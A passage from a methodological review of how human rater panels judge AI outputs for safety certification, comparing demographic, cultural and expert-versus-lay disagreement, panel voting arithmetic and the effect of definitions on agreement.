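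These estimates are also uncertain. The dataset has 15,000 ratings but only 100 raters. As Li and colleagues describe it, their analysis of traits allowed for differences between prompts but not for each rater's own severity. It therefore treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's traits, which makes chance patterns look significant. With 100 raters, 13 meaningless traits would on average explain about 13% of the differences between raters' average scores by chance. Chance may explain some of the 2.3% and probably more of the 6.9%, which relies on more predictors.

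A broader analysis avoids this problem and also finds small effects. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the countries of the raters. Their model gave each rater an individual level of severity. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity accounted for an average of about 5% of the variance between raters across the eight datasets, and had no significant effect in two of them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 2.3%, which is a share of all the variation in ratings rather than of the differences between raters.

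On average, about 95% of the variance in severity remains among people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing a panel on those traits would therefore remove only about 5% of the variance in panel strictness that comes from selecting raters at random. Balancing may still be worthwhile for legitimacy, or because groups differ sharply on particular outputs.

A person's past ratings are more informative than their demographics. Saakyan and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and others in which raters' individual behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Li and colleagues tested something similar by giving the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and having it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 25 points on average when it was given the group's mean ratings, and by 20 when it was given the person's own. A certifier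 would probably learn more about a rater from a set of trial items than from a demographic form.

### Swapping one group of raters for another

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) estimated how many verdicts would change if a different group did the rating, which explained variance doesn't show. They used DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, and recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, and each image received about 32 ratings. The images came from a contest to find unsafe outputs, and the researchers favoured those that had divided earlier annotators, so agreement was low, with a reliability coefficient of 0.24.

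The average differences between groups were modest. Rastogi and colleagues compared groups' ratings of harm to the raters themselves. The probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. Members of a group also agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. The agreement coefficient was 0.26 among Black raters and 0.23 between Black raters and everyone else. The gap was widest for Black raters aged 18 to 27, with coefficients of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else.

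Rastogi and colleagues then simulated a change of panel. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters, averaged each set, and checked whether the two averages fell on opposite sides of the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated the draw 100 times and counted an image only if the same reversal occurred in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters passed. White panels passed 17 that the others flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. Age made little difference for violent or sexually explicit images.

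Requiring a reversal in half of the draws is fairly strict, because if two groups are equally likely to flag an image, the chance that the first flags it and the second passes it is at most 25%. But repeated draws do not remove the luck in who rated each image. Each image had about 32 ratings across five ethnic groups, or roughly six per group, and drawing five ratings from six gives nearly the same panel every time. Six other people from the same group might not have flagged some of the 24 to 28 images. The counts for women and men are more reliable, because each gender supplied about 16 ratings per image.

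The size of the gap between groups also depends on what raters are asked. The DIVE raters scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed these ratings in *Just a strange pic*. Women averaged 0.98 and men 0.77 for harm to themselves, but 1.21 and 1.13 for harm to others. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.39 to 0.19. A certifier could therefore reduce group differences by asking about harm to others, but raters would then be guessing how other people react, and their guesses could agree and still be wrong.

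The difference between women's and men's harm ratings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so the many images that sexualised women do not seem to explain why women rated the set as more harmful. The difference between White and non-White raters also changed little when the researchers removed 200 images about race and nationality. It would therefore not be enough for a certifier to consult members of a group only about outputs that depict them.

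*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier, similar experiment using "specialised rater pools", groups of raters recruited for a shared identity. One pool consisted of African Americans, one of LGBTQ Americans and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, many of which mentioned one of the two groups. The average differences were again small. A control rater's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times an LGBTQ rater's, and did not differ significantly from an African American rater's. African American raters were more likely than the control pool to see threats and slightly less likely to see insults.

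On about 12% of comments, however, the average toxicity score of a specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, with differences in both directions. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with equal averages, and took this as support for specialised pools. The evidence is weaker than it looks. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two pools of five raters from the same population would differ by at least a point on over a tenth of comments. A second control pool would have shown how much of the 12% was due to chance. Goyal and colleagues also chose two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly higher than expected.

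Even the direction of a difference can vary between datasets. Women gave higher harm ratings than men in both PluriHarms and DIVE, but Goyal and colleagues cite an older study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings. Adjusting an all-male panel's scores by a fixed amount would therefore be no safer than adjusting one strict rater's scores that way.

### Raters from other countries

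The largest shift in verdicts in this literature came when raters from other countries judged an existing dataset. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, in *DIASAFETY-CC* (2025), asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Under the original labels, which the paper associates with Western raters, 501 of the exchanges (46%) were unsafe. The six new raters together marked 959 (88%) as unsafe.

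Part of this increase comes from the voting rule. Ajayi and colleagues counted an exchange as unsafe if at least three of the six raters did, so a tie was enough. Classifiers, not people, had produced the original labels in two of the five categories, but that does not explain the shift, because the unsafe share rose even further in the other three, from 49% to 95%.

The instructions may have mattered more than the raters' nationality. The new raters had to give a reason for each label, and they often faulted the chatbot for failing to challenge an offensive remark by the user. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures value confronting bad behaviour over tactfully ignoring it. But the guidelines also told raters that agreeing with a toxic prompt was unsafe, and the raters may have taken a failure to object as agreement. There was no new group of Western raters working under the same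 instructions, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from nationality. Three volunteers are also too few to represent a country, and the Nigerian raters agreed less among themselves (a kappa of 0.19) than all six raters did together (0.32).

How a certifier recruits its raters can also affect their judgments. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, found that safety judgments of chatbot conversations differed significantly between annotation platforms as well as between regions. If a certifier hires through one company in India and another in Britain, it may mistake a difference between the companies' workers for a difference between the countries.

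Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many individual verdicts depend on culture. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. An item counted as culturally sensitive if a majority would probably call it unsafe in one quadrant but safe in the other three. One such item was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

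In most of the datasets, between 11% and 14% of items were culturally sensitive in this sense. This estimate is generous, since a quadrant could qualify with only three ratings and, on graded scales, anything above "completely safe" usually counted as unsafe. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the share fell to about 3%. Ordinary outputs from a well-tested system would presumably include fewer such items. Even so, 3% of outputs could move a system across a strict pass mark.

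The four small language models that Saakyan and colleagues tried did not reliably imitate raters from regions where a certifier might be unable to recruit. On the one dataset in the test with judgments from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe. Stronger models may do better, but a certifier would still need real raters from each region to find out.

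### How a small difference decides a close case

Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another would flag a particular output, and that a panel of nine decides by majority. The output fails if at least five members flag it. If each member flags it independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

P(fail) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine members flag the output. With p = 0.4 the result is 27%, and with p = 0.6 it is 73%. The vote has widened a gap of 20 points between individuals into one of 46 points between panels, and a larger panel widens it further:

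| Panel size | Chance of failing, panel from the 40% group | Chance of failing, panel from the 60% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

A larger panel represents the group it was drawn from more accurately, so enlarging the panel makes the verdict more repeatable but also more dependent on which group the certifier recruited from. Drawing members at random from an equal mix of the two groups does not settle the case either. Each member would then have a 50% chance of flagging the output, and a panel of any odd size would be equally likely to reach either verdict.

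The same gap matters much less when neither group's flagging rate is near 50%. If 5% of one group and 25% of the other would flag an output, a panel of nine deciding by majority would almost never fail it if drawn from the first group, and would fail it 5% of the time if drawn from the second.

Real outputs can divide groups more sharply than 40 to 60. In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user tells a chatbot they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Among US raters, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called the exchange unsafe. At those rates, a panel of nine White raters deciding by majority vote would fail it 19% of the time, and a panel of nine Black raters would fail it 90% of the time. The gap is unlikely to be typical, because both groups were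 small and the paper uses the exchange to illustrate disagreement.

Differences between rater groups on individual outputs can change whether a system is certified. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, 900 would never be flagged by anyone, and each of the other 100 would be flagged by 40% of raters in one group and 60% in the other. Individual raters would then flag an average of 4% of all outputs in the first group and 6% in the second. Panels of nine deciding by majority vote would fail about 27 outputs if drawn from the first group and 73 if drawn from the second, for harm rates of 2.7% and 7.3%. If the pass mark were 5%, the first group would certify the system and the second would not. Yet group membership would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in individual labels, so a small share of explained variance does not guarantee that a certificate would survive a change of raters.

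This result depends on one group being stricter throughout. If each group were stricter on half of the disputed outputs, both panels would fail about 50 outputs and report the same rate, although they would object to different ones. The evidence is mixed on which pattern is more common. In the DIVE simulation, women flagged most of the images that men flagged and some others, which would raise the overall rate. Goyal and colleagues found differences in both directions, which would largely cancel out.

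### Is disagreement an error or information?

People who build datasets have usually treated disagreement among raters as noise and kept only the majority label or the average. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) sets out a model that helps to explain this view. Each output has a true severity, which every rater perceives in their own way and then translates into a score. Two people who see the same danger may give it a 2 and a 4 because one of them avoids the ends of the scale. If most disagreement comes from how raters use the scale, a certifier should correct for their habits and average the corrected scores.

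Harm ratings contain a good deal of error. When raters label offensive language and hate speech more than once, they often contradict their own earlier labels. Wang and colleagues found that some DIVE raters read a visual glitch, such as a distorted face, as a sign of pain or harm. In one exchange that Ajayi and colleagues studied, all six raters marked a chatbot's reply about abortion as unsafe, and the researchers thought the raters had missed its sarcasm. The best argument for treating disagreement as error is that a certificate has to give one answer, and known group differences explain so little of the disagreement that it would be strange to organise the whole procedure around them.

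But averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. Suppose that Black raters made up 13% of the pool for the lynching example, roughly the African American share of the US population, and that everyone else answered as the White raters did. Just over 40% of the pool would call the exchange unsafe, and a panel of nine deciding by majority would fail the exchange about 28% of the time. Majority voting would usually override the Black raters' judgment without giving any reason to think it mistaken. Disagreement that demographics don't explain isn't necessarily noise either, since people of the same age and ethnicity can hold different and settled values.

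Calling a rater mistaken also requires something to compare the rating with. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe true severity directly, and they use either trained raters' labels or the other raters' collective judgment instead. A rater can be accurate by one of these references and inaccurate by the other. The error view is much easier to defend for a wrong medical dose, which can be checked against facts outside the panel, than for an insult, where the reaction of the people it targets is a large part of the harm.

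Li and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues take the opposite view, that disagreement carries information a safety evaluation should keep. If a system has a harm rate of 2.7% for one group and 7.3% for another, an average of 5% matches neither group's rate and hides which group faces more risk. *GENDIS* (2026) analyses annotator disagreements in a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, and keeps each annotator's label beside the majority label. A certifier could do the same and publish a harm rate for each group.

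It is difficult for the certifier to turn several groups' rates into a single pass or fail. It could fail an output whenever any one group objects, but with more groups, it becomes more likely that at least one will object by chance. Suppose that 20% of people in each of ten groups would flag an output, so the groups do not differ, and that each group has a panel of five. Any given panel has about a 6% chance of reaching a majority against the output, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 45%. The certifier therefore fails more outputs as it recognises more groups, and someone has to decide which groups to recognise. Nor do members of a group share a single view. In DIVE, they agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders.

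Some differences also rest on values that a certifier may not want to enforce. Ajayi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement they found to cultures that do not accept same-sex relationships or abortion. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a message congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular, survival-oriented countries. A certifier takes a moral position whether they count both views equally or dismiss either as an error. Defenders of the information view can answer that separate rates at least let readers see which position the certifier took.

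Neither view has to hold for every disagreement, and evidence can show which one fits some of them. Raters' habits in using the scale change their scores but not the order in which they rank outputs, so if one rater consistently considers output A worse than B and another consistently considers B worse, adjusting their scales won't reconcile them. A difference between groups is more credible if the same raters show it again weeks later and if new raters from the same groups show it too. Li, Rastogi, Goyal, Ajayi and their respective colleagues each used one sample of raters for their comparison, so the main evidence still lacks the check with new raters.

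Whichever view a certifier takes, it would have to decide the make-up of the panel before anyone rates an output, and state it on the certificate. Otherwise, in the example of the 1,000 outputs, a company could use a trial run to pick the group that would pass its system.

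## Do experts judge harm more reliably than lay people?

Experts agreed with one another more than lay people did in the few studies that asked both groups the same question. But three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health agreed less than crowdworkers often do about hate speech. Experts and lay people can reach very different verdicts, so a certifier that replaces one group with the other may change how much harm it measures. In this research, "expert" can mean a psychiatrist, a company's policy specialist or an author of the study, who all know different things.

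### Safety experts and a crowd of 104

DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) is a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For its most detailed part, the researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, and had them all judge the same 350 conversations. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a yes to any question counted as an overall verdict of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

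An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The share labelled unsafe was therefore 26 percentage points higher for the experts than for the crowd majority. With a gap that large, a system could pass under one group's labels and fail under the other's at almost any pass mark.

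Majority voting probably produced part of the gap between experts and the crowd. Aroyo and colleagues' account of their sampling suggests that experts labeled about half of the conversations unsafe. If so, the crowd majority labeled about 24% unsafe, which is 26 points lower. But 33% of the individual crowd ratings were "unsafe", so about 9 of those points come from the vote, which discards minority objections. The other 17 points are the difference between the experts and the average lay rater, and would fall to 11 if the 6% of ratings that were "unsure" counted as unsafe.

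A certifier could require fewer votes to fail a conversation, say a third of the panel. That would catch more of the conversations the experts flagged, but also fail more of those they passed. The dataset is public and includes every rating, so a certifier could test different thresholds before choosing one.

The experts may also have applied a different standard. They write the company's guidelines for raters and oversee its safety evaluations, so they know how it interprets its own policy. Two of the 16 questions concerned policy on polarising topics and endorsements, such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. A lay rater may see nothing unsafe in a chatbot praising a product and, by everyday standards, would be right. To the extent that this explains the gap, the expert labels measure compliance with company policy, while the lay ratings are closer to a measure of public opinion.

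Some of the gap could be real leniency, with raters missing a danger or excusing it. The scoring rule may hide some of this leniency. If a rater mistakenly answered yes to each of the 16 questions only 1% of the time, about 15% of harmless conversations would be scored as unsafe. The 33% probably includes some of these accidental flags, which may make the raters look stricter than they were. To distinguish leniency from a different standard, researchers could show lay raters the experts' reasons, which DICES records, and see how many change their minds. They could also ask the experts for their personal view of each conversation in addition to the policy verdict.

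DICES cannot show whether the experts were more reliable, because it has only one expert label for each conversation. The experts who checked that label were reacting to a colleague's verdict, which probably hid some disagreement that independent ratings would have revealed.

### The same question for both groups

*Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) had experts and crowdworkers independently judge whether comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or a group. The average kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.36 between two crowdworkers. The experts labelled only 39 of the 498 threads the crowdworkers labelled, so the two figures may not cover the same comments.

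The experts were also the three authors, who had refined the guidelines together over several rounds of discussion. Outside specialists would presumably have agreed less. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that up to a third of expert annotators disagree about whether an average comment is toxic. Crowdworkers sometimes agreed with each other more than even Barbarestani and colleagues' experts did. When both members of a pair agreed that a comment targeted someone, the kappa for whether the target was a religion was 0.75 among crowdworkers and 0.61 among experts.

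The most useful result for a certifier is that the majority verdict of five crowdworkers agreed with the experts' combined labels as closely as individual experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.58 in both cases). This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because combined labels contain less noise than one expert's. Still, for hostile language, five lay raters together may predict the experts' verdict about as well as a single expert would.

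Experts have a clearer advantage in judging suicide risk. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, studied people who had posted in SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Raters placed each person at no, low, moderate or severe risk. Given the same detailed instructions, two specialists in suicide assessment agreed more closely (alpha 0.84) than the crowdworkers did (0.55). Two other specialists, with only short instructions and their own training, reached 0.77. The crowdworkers rated more people, so the comparison isn't exact, but the instructions cannot explain a gap this wide. Shing and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers had less training and probably cared less about the task.

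Both groups rated 245 people. The crowd's combined rating matched the specialists' for 123 of them, was higher for 84 and was lower for 38. The crowd put 96 people at severe risk, more than twice the specialists' 44. Of the 159 people the specialists put at moderate or severe risk, the crowd put 140 in one of those two categories, but it also put 32 of the other 86 people (37%) there. Shing and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed cases when the aim is to find people who need help. In certification, though, false alarms would be a serious problem. At the same rate, a system that produced no harmful outputs would appear to fail on 37% of its outputs.

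The crowd in Shing and colleagues' study was too cautious about suicide risk, whereas the DICES crowd judged safe much of what the experts flagged. Shing and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two novices rated distress in tweets lower than an expert did. A certifier therefore can't correct lay ratings by assuming that lay raters are always too lenient or always too strict.

Some training in the subject may not be enough to close the gap. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), three final-year psychology students labelled suicide risk in text from psychological counselling. Their kappas over the first three batches were between 0.51 and 0.57, closer to those of Shing's crowdworkers than to those of the specialists, although the students used a different set of categories, which the researchers were still revising.

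### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Specialists have agreed much less when judging the quality of a chatbot's reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems ranging from attention deficit to suicidal thoughts. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity and likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The ICC for a single rater was 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Across the eight factors, it ranged from 0.09 for how clear the chatbot was about its limits to 0.30 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores gave ICCs between 0.22 and 0.56.

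Alpha for the psychiatrists' ratings was −0.20. The study presents this as disagreement worse than chance, in which one rater scored high when the others scored low. But a steady difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They never rank two replies in opposite orders, but alpha is close to −1 because their scores for the same reply always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only half the time. The psychiatrists' ratings came fairly close to this pattern. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and another used 3, 4 and 5.

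The psychiatrists explained the difference in interviews after the rating. The strict one gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and more psychiatric knowledge would not settle which is right. If a certifier chose the stricter requirement, a lay rater could probably check it as well as a psychiatrist.

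The psychiatrists also differed more broadly in what they looked for in a reply. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Another gave more weight to whether the user would then seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail. The strictest looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. According to the study, averaging such ratings produces a score that reflects none of the three outlooks.

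That argument is convincing for clarity about limits, where the scores match what the psychiatrists said in the interviews. It is less certain for the other factors, because people asked to explain their ratings afterwards may describe them as more principled than they were. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement arose because individual psychiatrists were inconsistent in their own ratings. Such inconsistency can be considerable even among experienced raters.

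The study reports the widest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although its figures are marginally higher for replies that reinforced hallucinations. The average distance between the psychiatrists' scores and their mean, which the study uses to measure disagreement, was 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed somewhat more where a mistake could be fatal. The difference between suicidal thoughts and attention deficit was statistically significant (p = 0.02). However, these categories ranked second and last of ten for disagreement, and unless the researchers chose them in advance, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

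Distances of about half a point also suggest that the low ICCs are partly due to the replies, because an ICC falls when the replies are similar. The strictest psychiatrist's scores on the two harm scales were bunched at one end, averaging more than 4.7 out of 5. The study describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist thought nearly all the replies were safe or nearly all were dangerous.

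### Why other specialists agreed

In another study, three psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly when grading suicide risk in SuicideWatch posts. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, used a four-level rubric that runs from passing mentions of suicide to attempts and imminent danger. Kim, a psychiatrist who wrote the rubric, labelled all 516 posts, and then he and two colleagues independently labelled a random sample of 20. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.96 for each pair, even though the colleagues had no training beyond the written rubric.

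The task was narrower than rating a chatbot's reply, because the rubric ties its levels to things a reader can often point to in the text, such as a method, access to the means, a note or a goodbye. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had to guess how an unseen user would react, and one said that each rater might imagine a different person. They also had to decide what a chatbot ought to do, and psychiatry has no settled standard for that.

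The mix of posts also raised the coefficient. Each pair of psychiatrists gave different levels to only two or three of the 20 posts, and never differed by more than one level. Krishnan and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between two raters with those expected by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

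Three one-level differences in 20 posts give an average squared difference of 0.15. In the full set of posts, 25% were at the lowest level and 41% at the highest, because the researchers had favoured levels that were scarce in their collection. With so many posts at the ends of the scale, the average expected by chance is about 2.9, so kappa is 0.95. If the posts had been split evenly between the two middle levels, the chance average would be 0.5, and the same three differences would give a kappa of 0.70. Unweighted kappa for the actual mix of levels would be about 0.79.

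Twenty posts are also too few for a precise estimate. If two psychiatrists agree on 17 of 20, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. A random sample of 20 would contain only about two posts at the second level, passive thoughts of suicide, which is the level that every automated method in the study was worst at identifying. All three psychiatrists worked in the same hospital department. Krishnan and colleagues claim only that clinicians other than its author can understand the rubric.

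Larger studies of suicide risk have found less agreement, but still far more than among the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), four psychiatrists graded 500 Reddit users on a similar scale and reached an alpha of 0.69. Shing's four specialists averaged 0.81. So the small sample is unlikely to explain most of the difference, and the task probably matters more.

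Even when raters agree about a post, they may be wrong about the person who wrote it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgment predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

Clinicians can also agree about chatbots if the questions are specific enough. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated how safely a chatbot dealt with suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They used a 30-item form about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety when one was needed. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. The conditions favoured agreement, because all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that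 developed the test, and received training beforehand and feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

The same data suggest that qualifications matter even among clinicians. Each conversation had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists as raters. When they split two to one, the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with the roughly 38 expected if all three raters had been equally likely to dissent. The psychologists may have had better judgment or known the rubric better.

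Clinicians appear to agree less when the question is broader. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether replies about mental health were desirable or undesirable and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians call the same share of replies desirable, kappa is at most 0.42 for 71% agreement and at most 0.54 for 77%.

A strict definition can produce high agreement in other fields too. For *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), three AI safety researchers used one set of criteria to judge 32,592 AI-generated clips with sound. All three agreed on 96% of the clips, with a kappa of 0.93. But neither this study nor Bentley's gave the same task to lay raters, so the agreement may come more from the definitions than from expertise.

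### What a rater has to know

The studies that compare experts with lay people suggest that expertise matters most when the evidence of harm lies outside the output. Lay people can judge insults and stereotypes, especially ones that target them, because the evidence is in the text, and specialists who study such language have only a modest advantage. But even a careful reader can't recognize a medical error without knowing the right answer.

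| Kind of harm | What the rater has to know | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, slur or stereotype | How the people concerned would take it, and the local language and customs | Lay raters, including people from the group concerned |
| Breach of a specific rule, such as failing to say that the user is talking to an AI | The rule | Lay raters |
| Poor response to someone in crisis | Which signs point to danger and what help is suitable | Clinicians, though lay raters may be able to check specific steps |
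| Medical error | The correct answer, and what would happen to a patient who followed the wrong one | Clinicians in the relevant field |
| Dangerous technical instructions | Whether they would work, and how much they add to what is easily available | Specialists in the relevant technology |

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where physicians answer the public and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 44% of the model's answers low in accuracy. Lay people then read doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers without knowing which was which. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the advice.

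Medical answers can be hard for lay readers to judge. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The physician said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Someone without medical training could easily think the model's answer was more careful.

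This is good evidence that lay people overlook medical errors, but it does not measure how often they would miss a dangerous one. Participants rated whether answers were valid and trustworthy, and nobody asked them to look for harm. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been merely incomplete. Presentation also influenced the study's experts, who rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source, so a certifier should hide the source from specialists as well as from lay raters.

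Persuasive explanations make errors harder for lay people to catch. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI tool. The tool's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, so practical experience seems to have protected people better than book learning in this experiment.

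The physicians were less protected when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This is a problem for certification because raters normally read the system's output first. A certifier could instead have specialists write down what a correct answer should contain before they see the system's answer. Lay raters would gain much less from this because they have no independent answer to write down.

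There seems to be no published comparison of lay and expert ratings of dangerous technical instructions, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate material about nuclear reactors or computer attacks may not know enough to have a real opinion about the danger, and may respond to the wording instead. It cites the PluriHarms ratings, in which prompts with the same meaning but different wording received scores up to 100 points apart on a 100-point scale. A gap that large was not typical, and the raters were judging requests rather than a system's answers.

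If lay raters do respond mainly to wording, they may flag a harmless textbook explanation because its subject sounds alarming, and pass a step that would help someone cause serious harm because it reads like routine chemistry or computer code. Adding more lay raters would not help, because they would lack the same knowledge.

A certifier could have lay panels judge offence and specialists judge technical and medical content. But lay raters can't be relied on to refer difficult outputs to a specialist, since they have no reason to ask for help with a wrong answer that looks fine. Assigning outputs by the subject of the user's question would be safer, because a clinician would then see every answer about medication, including those that look harmless.

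## Do definitions, guidelines and training make raters agree?

A short definition of harm does little to make lay raters agree. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 internet users to judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. They randomly assigned 25 of them to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 to see no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Across both groups and all three questions, alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers knew the subject, but their own alpha was only 0.38 when they labelled 541 tweets, with two people for each tweet.

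The definition did change people's answers. Participants who had not seen it called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. For those who had seen it, both figures were 32.6%, and they answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Only the difference in bans was statistically significant. The share of one group that called a tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.895 with the share of the other group, so the two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worst.

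Ross and colleagues think the participants partly adjusted their opinions to the definition. But Twitter's definition lists things users may not do, so some people may have applied that list when answering the ban question without changing their opinions. Either way, a certifier that counted bans would have recorded nearly twice as many failures from the group with the definition.

A larger experiment suggests that the content of a definition matters more than its length. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, they randomly gave each participant one of three definitions, in a short or long version. For "linguistic bias", the average rating on a six-point scale was 3.77 when the definition concerned slanted word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels.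 The longer versions barely improved agreement, with an alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.35 for the short ones. Both figures overstate agreement because they pool four kinds of bias with different average scores, and within three of the four kinds alpha was below 0.2. The study tested media bias rather than harm, but a certifier faces a similar choice if "harmful" could mean either insulting to a group or likely to get someone hurt.

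### Raters' own views or a written rule

A certifier has to decide whether it wants raters' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose one openly, because vague instructions produce labels that are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

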